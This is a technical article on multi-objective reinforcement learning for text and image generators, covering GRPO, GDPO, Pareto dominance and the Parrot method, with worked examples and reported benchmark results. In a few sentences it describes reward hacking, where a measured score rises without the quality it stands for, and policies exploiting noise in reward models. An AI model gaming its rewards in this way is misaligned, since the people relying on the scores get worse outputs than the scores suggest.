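# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for generative models with several reward signals

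## Rewards, samples and Pareto dominance

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on several reward signals at once. For a generative model, which produces text or images, the rewards are scores for qualities of its outputs, such as an answer's correctness, safety and length, or how closely an image follows the prompt and how attractive people tend to find it. These scores often conflict. In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied image models that render written words and found that high accuracy in the lettering can make images less attractive and less faithful to the prompt.

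A training method needs a rule for what counts as an improvement when one score rises and another falls. The usual rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. A smaller group of methods instead compares outputs by Pareto dominance, under which one output beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Several of these methods exclude some outputs from training. Both approaches build on the same single-reward training methods.

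### Learning from one reward

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and an output drawn from it during training is called a sample. A reward model or a fixed rule scores the samples, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring samples more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This doesn't require examples of correct outputs. The adjusted policy then generates new samples and the process repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

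The adjustment follows the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the average reward climbs fastest. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to sample $y$ on prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the sample's score. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

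where $J$ is the average reward and the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own samples. The factor on the right is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The factor in brackets is a plain number, the advantage, and its sign decides whether the optimizer moves along that direction or against it.

The baseline $b(x)$ may depend on the prompt but not on the sample. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and there is no baseline, no sample has a negative factor, so the optimizer pushes up bad samples along with good ones. The policy then improves only because good samples are pushed up more, which works over a very large number of samples but is mostly noise over a handful. With a baseline near the typical score, a poor sample gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely at once. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$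 over the policy's own samples is zero, and so is that average times $b(x)$. Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while reducing the variance of the gradient estimate.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on chatbots, gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, did away with that network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of $G$ samples for the same prompt, 64 in that work, and takes the group's own mean as the baseline:

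$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A sample's advantage therefore depends on the other samples in its group. For example, a middling answer gets a positive advantage if most of the others are worse, but the same answer gets a negative advantage if most are better.

The group mean technically breaks the rule about baselines because it includes the sample's own score, but the harm is slight. Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other samples. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the other samples for image models and also drops the standard deviation.

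That division is the more contentious part of the formula. It enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all samples get the same score. If one answer out of 64 is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas if half of them are right, each right answer gets 1. Lambert describes this as a bias with some merit, because a problem that the model solves once in 64 attempts may be the one worth learning from. When all samples score the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) set a small minimum value for the denominator.

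Optimizers often take several steps on one batch, by which time the policy is no longer the one that drew the samples. GRPO handles this as PPO does. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of sample $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that drew it. GRPO then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

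Clipping stops a sample from contributing to the update once its probability has moved by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the wanted direction. The last term penalizes, with strength $\beta$, the distance between the policy and the model before this training. A sample whose advantage is zero adds nothing to the sum, so setting the advantage to zero is a simple way to discard a sample, though by then the computer has already generated and scored it.

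Text models generate an answer token by token, and in this basic form of GRPO every token of an answer has the same advantage. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward is zero until the final image. The policy gradient needs $\log \pi_\theta$, which is intractable to compute exactly for a finished image but easy to compute for a single step, because the usual samplers draw the next image from a Gaussian whose center the network predicts. The gradient for an image is then a sum over its steps, with each term multiplied by the same final score. Newer image models use flow matching, which is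 deterministic after the first draw of noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds randomness to every step in a way that leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. It also trains on cruder images made in 10 steps and keeps 40 steps for actual use. *AdaGRPO* (2026) starts from the same arrangement, with one group-normalized advantage for all the steps of an image.

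This works very well with a single reward. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions, from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 92%. They also tracked four measures of image quality that were not in the reward, to check for reward hacking, where the measured score rises but the quality it should represent does not. Those measures held up when training included the penalty on distance from the starting policy. When they trained on a human-preference score without the penalty, the images lost their diversity. Besides keeping the policy near its starting point, another protection is to score the neglected qualities too, which means the reward is several numbers instead of one.

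### Several rewards and their weighted sum

A reward vector is the list of scores a sample receives, one entry per reward. Suppose a policy generates six images for one prompt. One reward model scores how well each image matches the prompt, and another scores its beauty, both from 0 to 1. The six images average 0.55 for prompt match and 0.50 for beauty.

| Image | Prompt match | Beauty | Equal-weight score | Score minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
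|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.025 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.650 | +0.125 | +1.13 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.600 | +0.075 | +0.68 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.550 | +0.025 | +0.23 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | −0.225 | −2.03 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.550 | +0.025 | +0.23 |

GRPO needs one number per sample, and the quickest way to get one is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it with positive weights that sum to 1. The three right-hand columns use a weight of one half for each reward. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this "early scalarization" because it combines the reward vector into a single score before any learning.

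Under equal weights the optimizer makes B, C, D and F more likely and A and E less likely. A small change in the weights would reverse this for A or F. A's advantage turns positive when the weight on prompt match exceeds 0.53, so weights of 0.55 on prompt match and 0.45 on beauty would train the model to produce more images like A. F falls below the mean when the weight on prompt match exceeds 0.57. D stays above the mean at every positive weight on prompt match, because it beats the group mean on that reward and equals it on beauty.

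Hayes and colleagues object to fixing weights in advance. Engineers pick some weights, train, look at the behavior and pick again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind, and object that it leaves engineers making trade-offs that should be made by the people who will live with the result. Weights also don't translate into outcomes in any simple way, so doubling the weight on a reward doesn't necessarily double what the policy achieves on it.

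The ranking also depends on the scale of each reward. If the beauty model's scores ranged from 0 to 10 and the other model's stayed between 0 and 1, the plain sum would rank the six images C, F, B, D, E, A. Image A would drop from fifth place to last and F would overtake B, even though the images are the same. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them removes this effect, but the weights still have to be chosen.

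### Dominance between samples

Pareto dominance doesn't require weights or common units. One sample dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 0.7 and 0.6 against D's 0.6 and 0.5. C dominates F because they tie on prompt match and C scores higher on beauty. B, C, D and F all dominate E. In total, one image dominates the other in six of the fifteen pairs. In the other nine, each image is better on one reward, so neither dominates. Five of those nine pairs involve A, because it has the best prompt match and the worst beauty in the group.

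The non-dominated set consists of the samples that no other sample in the group dominates, here A, B and C. *Hybridizing Non-dominated Sorting Algorithms* (2017) describes non-dominated sorting, which removes this set as the first layer, removes the samples that are non-dominated among the rest as the second layer, and repeats until no samples are left. For the six images, the layers are {A, B, C}, {D, F} and {E}, in that order.

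Non-dominated sorting comes from evolutionary computation, where programs breed populations of candidate solutions and select which ones survive. The early version needed on the order of $MN^3$ operations for $N$ candidates and $M$ objectives. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced an algorithm that reduced this to $MN^2$, according to *Merge Non-Dominated Sorting Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* (2018). For a group of 64 images and two rewards, $MN^2$ is about 8,000, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate the images.

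A method that pushes samples down as well as up must also identify the worst ones. The bottom set consists of the samples that dominate no other sample in the group. Fan and colleagues find it by flipping the sign of every reward and repeating the search for non-dominated samples. In the example, B dominates D and E, C dominates E and F, and D and F each dominate E, so the bottom set is A and E. It therefore differs from the last layer of the sorting, which contains only E.

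Image A is in both sets because no image dominates it and it dominates none. Fan and colleagues call the bottom set the "fully dominated set", which is an awkward name because the set can contain a sample that nothing dominates. With two rewards, any sample that alone has the best score on one and alone has the worst score on the other will be in both sets. Rewards that conflict tend to produce such samples.

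Dominance and the weighted sum disagree about three of the six images. A is non-dominated but scores below average under equal weights. D and F are dominated but score above average. The weighted sum is not mistaken about D and F, because the policy gradient compares a sample with what the policy produces on average. D is better than that average, so shifting probability from an average sample to D raises the weighted score. Dominance compares D with the other images in its group, and D is dominated only because the policy also drew B.

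Dominance also ignores the size of a difference. F is in the second layer because C scores a tenth of a point higher on beauty, and noise in the reward model could easily reverse that gap. A would stay in the first layer even with a beauty score of zero, as long as no other image reached 0.9 on prompt match, whereas its weighted sum would fall.

### Dominance between policies

The comparisons so far have been between single images, but the goal of training is a good policy, and researchers compare policies by their average rewards. Golan and colleagues write $J_m(\pi)$ for policy $\pi$'s average score on reward $m$, taken over prompts and over the policy's own samples. One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Hayes and colleagues point out that dominance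 gives only a partial order. Unlike a single reward, it can't rank every pair of policies, so there may be no best policy until somebody says how much each reward matters.

The definition has the same form as the one for samples, so the two are easy to confuse, but a policy can be dominated even if all its samples are non-dominated. Take a policy that answers the prompt with A half the time and with C half the time. Both images belong to the non-dominated set. The policy averages 0.65 for prompt match and 0.45 for beauty, and a policy that always produces B, with 0.7 and 0.6, beats it on both. A method that rewards samples for being non-dominated would still reward A and C, whether or not B is also sampled.

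Suppose a policy can freely shift probability between its outputs on a given prompt. If it sometimes produces D and could produce B instead, moving that probability from D to B raises both average rewards. A policy on the Pareto front has no such moves left, so avoiding dominated samples is necessary for being on the front, though not sufficient. This is the reason to train on dominance between samples. Real policies have less freedom because they share one set of parameters across all prompts, and a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another.

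Averages can also be the wrong measure. Hayes and colleagues distinguish cases where people benefit from the average over many runs from cases where they benefit from each outcome singly, such as a patient who receives one treatment and lives with its results. Someone who asks for one image is in a similar position. If this person cares about whichever of the two scores is lower, a policy that alternates between A and C gives them 0.25 on average, because they receive either A, whose lower score is 0.1, or C, whose lower score is 0.4. They would do better with a policy that always produced E, which gives 0.3 even though it is the worst image in the group by almost any measure. Yet the alternating policy looks acceptable if each score is averaged first, because the lower of the two averages is 0.45. For a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of weighted sums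 equals the weighted sum of the averages.

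## Adding rewards on a common scale (GDPO)

A plain sum of rewards depends on their units. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), developed at NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), removes this dependence by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. It discards no samples. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed a similar method, which reweights rewards according to their variances and outperformed GRPO in machine translation and instruction following.

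### What GRPO loses by adding first

Liu and colleagues consider a case with two samples per prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, so each sample's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages. So do totals of 0 and 2, because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double. (These figures divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation. The six-image table divides by $G$, which would give −1 and 1.) Liu and colleagues argue that when one sample earns neither reward, the signal should be stronger if the other earns both than if it earns only one.

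GRPO still ranks the two samples correctly in all three cases, but it loses the size of the gap between them, as it also does with a single graded reward. Summing several rewards also discards how well a sample did on each one. Images D and F both have an equal-weight score of 0.55, so they get the same advantage, although D matches the prompt better and F is more beautiful. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that if the other samples in the group stay fixed, summed GRPO gives a sample the same advantage for any two reward vectors with the same total.

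Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages again reflect the size of the gap (±0.5 and ±1 in the first two cases), but samples with equal totals still get equal advantages. Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of samples or rewards grows. Leaving out the division added only a few to GRPO's count, while GDPO produced many more. The count alone is weak evidence, because adding random noise to the scores would also raise it.

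### Normalizing each reward first

Write $r_{i,k}$ for sample $i$'s score on reward $k$. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies by the weights and adds, then normalizes the result over the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

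The last step stops the advantages from growing as engineers add rewards. The $S_i$ of each group already sum to zero, so this step only divides every $S_i$ by the same number, which doesn't change their signs or ranking. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge without this step.

For the six images, with a weight of 1 on each reward and before the batch step, the calculation gives:

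| Image | Prompt match, normalized | Beauty, normalized | GDPO sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.70 | −1.68 | +0.02 | −0.23 |
| B | +0.73 | +0.42 | +1.15 | +1.13 |
| C | −0.73 | +1.26 | +0.53 | +0.68 |
| D | +0.24 | 0.00 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| E | −1.21 | −0.84 | −2.05 | −2.03 |
| F | −0.73 | +0.84 | +0.11 | +0.23 |

D and F now differ. A has the strongest signal in the group on both rewards, but the two signals nearly cancel, so A affects the update about as little as a discarded sample.

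The differences from GRPO are small here because GDPO is still a weighted sum within each group. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as dividing its weight by that number. Prompt match varies slightly less than beauty in this group, so its share of the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.536, just above the 0.53 at which A's advantage turns positive.

The change is larger between groups. GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, whereas under GDPO the spread depends on how far the rewards agree. For two equally weighted rewards with within-group correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. It is 2 when the rewards agree perfectly and 0.99 for the six images, where $\rho$ is −0.51. The batch step divides all groups by the same number, so prompts on which the rewards agree have more influence on the policy. This is why, in the two-sample case, totals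 of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41 while totals of 0 and 1 give ±0.71.

GDPO still loses some distinctions between samples. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three samples score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's sum is also zero, contrary to what they write, because each sample's normalized scores on the two rewards are nonzero but exact opposites.

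### Tool calling, mathematics and coding

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-Instruct, a small open language model, to call external software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the answer, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool names and parameters with the right ones. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the model for 100 steps with four samples per prompt, repeated each training run five times, and tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gaps were smaller for the 3-billion model, with average accuracy of 40.9% for GDPO and 39.2% for GRPO, and 82.2% and 81.6% of answers in the right format.

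They also trained the smaller model with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. It reached 29.3% accuracy, and none of its answers had the right format. In this task the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward spans only one, so a plain sum gives format little influence. Some of GDPO's advantage may therefore come from rebalancing the two rewards, which a larger weight on format might also have done.

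That explanation doesn't carry over to the mathematics experiment, where both rewards were 0 or 1: one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, a hard contest for American high-school students, they found:

| Model | Accuracy before / GRPO / GDPO | Over the length limit before / GRPO / GDPO |
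|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. The accuracy gains are less certain than the length gains because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a difference of three percentage points is equivalent to about one question. The mathematics results also lack a measure of spread across repeated runs.

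The training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show both methods reaching a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall and its longest answer in each batch grew sharply, while GDPO continued to improve on both. If the benchmark scores come from the end of training, part of GDPO's lead on this model reflects GRPO's late decline, and stopping GRPO at step 400 might have narrowed the gap.

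For coding, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points across all four benchmarks, with about the same number of overlong answers. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO lowered the share of overlong answers by 2.7 to 4.1 points and the share of answers with bugs by 0.7 to 2 points.

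### Why an easy reward can win whatever its weight

Both methods satisfied the length limit first because it is much easier to write a short answer than a correct one. An obvious remedy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditional reward, which pays for an easy quality only once a harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

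$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,]$$

The last factor is 1 when the harder reward reaches the threshold and 0 when it doesn't. In this experiment an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit:

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
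| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Cutting the weight to a quarter barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Fewer than 5% did, compared with 85.6% before training, and accuracy stayed below the original 55.4%.

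One reason may be that when all the answers to a problem are wrong, correctness can't separate them, so length alone decides the advantages. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the weighted length score, which cancels the weight, so weights of 0.25 and 1 give identical advantages. Under GDPO, a smaller weight shrinks these advantages but doesn't change their signs.

Groups with a rare success have a related problem. Suppose one of 16 answers is right but too long, eight are wrong and short, and seven are wrong and long. With equal weights, the right answer and the eight short wrong ones each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all nine an advantage of 0.88. GDPO favors the right answer, giving it 2.87 before the batch step because correctness varies so little in this group, but the short wrong answers still get 0.74 and become more likely. With the conditional reward, none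 of the 16 gets a length reward, and both methods give the right answer 3.87 and the others −0.26.

GDPO magnifies whichever reward varies least in the group, rather than favoring hard rewards as such. Late in training, the reward that varies least is often the easy one. If 15 of 16 answers are short and eight are right, including the long one, GDPO gives the long answer an advantage of −2.87, while GRPO gives it −0.88. This may be why GDPO left fewer overlong answers than GRPO at every weight in the table.

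Conditional rewards also made the weights more useful, since each cut in the length weight now increased the share of answers that exceeded the length limit. Under GDPO, though, the first cut raised that share from 12.3% to 31.9%, and later cuts hardly changed it. GDPO with a conditional reward at full weight was clearly the best combination for both accuracy and brevity. GRPO came within a point of its accuracy only when half of GRPO's answers exceeded the limit.

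### Small differences and noise

Magnifying a reward that hardly varies is risky when the variation is noise. Suppose a third model scores the six images for safety and gives A 0.991 and the others 0.990. Under a plain sum, A's advantage barely changes, from −0.23 to −0.22. Under GDPO, A's normalized safety score is 2.24, which is larger than its signal on prompt match. Its total rises from 0.02 to 2.25, making A the most strongly rewarded image in the group because of a 0.001 difference in safety scores.

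GRPO has the same weakness with one reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 get about the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on that prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that in image training, reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the tiny spread leads the policy to optimize for meaningless differences. Summing several rewards lets one with a wide spread outweigh the noise in one with a narrow spread, but GDPO removes this partial protection.

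How much this matters depends on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned model supplied noisy, finely graded scores, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Most of the rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments were exact yes-or-no checks, which suit GDPO.

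### Results from later users

BalCapRL, a system from Apple for training models to describe images, applied GDPO to the less favorable kind of reward. Language models judged each caption's precision, its coverage of a reference caption and its writing, all on continuous scales. Ye and colleagues then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with the three rewards summed before normalization. This left the model worse than before training on all three benchmarks. Its score for correct and complete captions fell from 43.3 to 38.0, whereas GDPO raised it to 52.0 despite the noisy judges.

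GDPO needed a conditional reward here as well. Ye and colleagues rewarded good writing only if a caption was between half and twice as long as the reference. Without any length rule, the policy wrote very short captions, probably because they risked fewer mistakes, and the same score fell to 39.0. An upper limit alone didn't help, which makes sense because the captions were already too short.

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same normalization for language models that produce several tokens in each pass through the network. The rewards were correctness and the number of tokens per pass. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full method reached 90.3% accuracy at 5.58 tokens per pass, compared with 85.3% and 4.96 when the rewards were summed before normalization. Removing an extra loss that directly raises the probability of correct answers reduced accuracy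 more, to 80.7%. The method also skips any prompt where no answer is correct or where all answers have nearly the same speed. This guards against the two problems described above, an easy reward acting alone and a tiny spread.

Other comparisons found a much smaller advantage for GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on faithfulness to the prompt and on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other. But when they compared GDPO with a plain weighted sum on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a judge preferred GDPO's images only 51.3% of the time, a margin that chance could easily produce with 1,000 prompts.

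*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) tested both methods on coding with seven rewards and four model sizes. Average scores differed by less than 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3% at the largest. Four of the seven rewards form a chain in which code must parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. Such rewards tend to rise together, so normalizing them separately may help less. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) argues that opposing advantages cancel in GDPO's sum, but found that GDPO performed about as well as GRPO with two tool-calling rewards and mostly better with three.

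Splitting a reward into many parts can make GDPO perform worse than a plain sum. Ban and colleagues measured faithfulness with a checklist averaging about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. When they normalized each question separately instead of normalizing the checklist's overall score, GDPO did worse than the weighted sum. Each question then counts as a full reward, so a prompt with more questions puts more weight on faithfulness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a failed run with five separately normalized rewards and attributes the failure to dilution. If five rewards are weighted equally, correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight. The three variants tried afterwards also failed to beat the guide's existing method, though one of them ran out of memory. The guide recommends keeping correctness dominant and giving the other rewards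 only when the answer is correct.

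## Training only on non-dominated images (Parrot)

GDPO changes how the rewards are added but still uses every sample in the update. In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) brought a different method to image generators, scoring a batch of images on several rewards and training only on the non-dominated ones. They wanted to avoid tuning four weights by hand, which takes many training runs. Later researchers adopted the selection step, altered it and tested it against weighted sums.

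Parrot also includes a prompt expander, a language model that is unrelated to dominance. It adds detail to short prompts, turning "A boat" into something like a green boat on the water at sunset. Lee and colleagues train the expander and the image model together. Most of their published results come from the combined system, so it takes some care to work out how much the selection contributed.

### The algorithm

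Each iteration takes one prompt from the training set and goes through the rewards in turn. For each reward $k$, the program does the following:

1. The expander rewrites the prompt.
2. The program puts a short marker that names reward $k$ in front of the expanded prompt.
3. The image model draws a batch of $N$ images for this prompt.
4. The reward models score every image on all the rewards, not only on reward $k$.
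5. Non-dominated sorting finds the batch's non-dominated set.
6. The program gives the remaining images a reward of zero and updates both networks.

The update to the image model follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n(\mathcal{P})} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} r_k(x_i, c_k) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{i,t-1} \mid x_{i,t},\, t,\, c_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the non-dominated set, $n(\mathcal{P})$ is the number of images in it, $c_k$ is the expanded prompt with the marker for reward $k$, and the last sum runs over the $T$ denoising steps of an image. Whether an image is in $\mathcal{P}$ depends on all the rewards, but its weight in the update depends only on reward $k$. Dividing by $n(\mathcal{P})$ instead of $N$ keeps the update from shrinking when $\mathcal{P}$ contains few images.

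Parrot's formula has no baseline, so a reward of zero only removes an image from the sum, whereas in GRPO it would usually fall below the group mean and make the image less likely. The remaining images all become more likely as long as their scores are positive, including those that score poorly on reward $k$.

Parrot keeps A, B and C from the six example images when the two rewards are prompt match and beauty. The table assumes that both batches happened to contain the same six images, and it leaves out the division by three.

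| Image | Multiplier, prompt-match marker | Multiplier, beauty marker | Total | Total without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

B dominates D, so D gets no push, even though its total without selection is higher than A's and it matches the prompt better than C does.

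The discarded images still lose probability on average, because subtracting a baseline from the multipliers wouldn't change the expected gradient. The six multipliers under the prompt-match marker average 0.33, so the update has roughly the same expected effect as one that gives A +0.57, B +0.37, C +0.07 and each of the other three −0.33. Parrot therefore pushes D down as hard as E, the worst image in the group, but indirectly and with more noise than an explicit negative advantage would.

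Black and colleagues describe a simpler, related method that trains only on images whose reward passes a threshold, which they note amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning a model on the best of its own outputs. Parrot replaces the threshold with non-dominance, keeps the reward as a multiplier, and uses the policy gradient over denoising steps instead of the ordinary training loss for diffusion models.

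After training, the program puts all the reward markers in front of the prompt. A user can also choose one or two markers to favor the qualities they stand for.

The expander creates a problem of its own, because the added details can crowd out what the user asked for. A diffusion model normally predicts the noise in an image twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Lee and colleagues combine three predictions instead:

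$$\bar\epsilon = 5\,\epsilon(\text{user's prompt}) + 5\,\epsilon(\text{expanded prompt}) - 9\,\epsilon(\text{no prompt})$$

The factors of 5 were chosen by comparing images. Raising one relative to the other moves the image towards either the user's words or the added detail.

### Set-up and share of images kept

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 16 A100 processors, updating only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to regions of the image. The prompt expander was a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They first trained it on 360,000 pairs of short and expanded prompts, then used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights.

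The four rewards were aesthetics, human preference, prompt match and sentiment. The aesthetics reward came from a model trained on ratings of photographs. Lee and colleagues trained the human preference model on 500,000 human choices between generated images. Prompt match came from CLIP, which measures how similar an image is to a text. The sentiment reward came from a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to evoke positive feelings.

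Parrot reports that about 20% to 30% of the images in each batch of 256 were non-dominated, or roughly 50 to 75 images. The rest each took 50 denoising steps to generate but were not used in the update.

The share of non-dominated images rose slightly during training. Lee and colleagues don't explain the rise. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards can often improve together while a model is still poor, and that they conflict mainly near the Pareto front. This may explain the rise. As a policy uses up the easy improvements, its images would differ more in which reward they favor and less in overall quality, so fewer would dominate one another.

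### Results on PartiPrompts

Lee and colleagues tested the models on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts, with 32 images per prompt. They compared Parrot with DPOK, an earlier reinforcement learning method for image models, and Promptist, an earlier system that trains a prompt expander without changing the image model. They trained DPOK on a weighted sum of the rewards, with a weight of 0.25 on each. They always scored prompt match against the user's original prompt.

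| Model | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Human preference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original prompts* | | | | | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2322 | 0.5755 | 0.1930 | 0.3010 | 0.3254 |
| DPOK, weighted sum | 0.2337 | 0.5813 | 0.1932 | 0.3013 | 0.3273 |
| Parrot, only image model trained | 0.2509 | 0.7073 | 0.3337 | 0.3052 | 0.3992 |
| Parrot, expander switched off after training | 0.2355 | 0.6034 | 0.2009 | 0.3018 | 0.3354 |
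| *Expanded prompts* | | | | | |
| Promptist | 0.1449 | 0.6783 | 0.2759 | 0.2518 | 0.3377 |
| Parrot, only expander trained | 0.1659 | 0.6492 | 0.2617 | 0.3131 | 0.3474 |
| Parrot, both trained separately | 0.1661 | 0.6308 | 0.2566 | 0.3084 | 0.3404 |
| Parrot, human preference as only reward | 0.1543 | 0.5961 | 0.3528 | 0.2562 | 0.3398 |
| Parrot, full system | 0.1667 | 0.7396 | 0.3411 | 0.3132 | 0.3901 |

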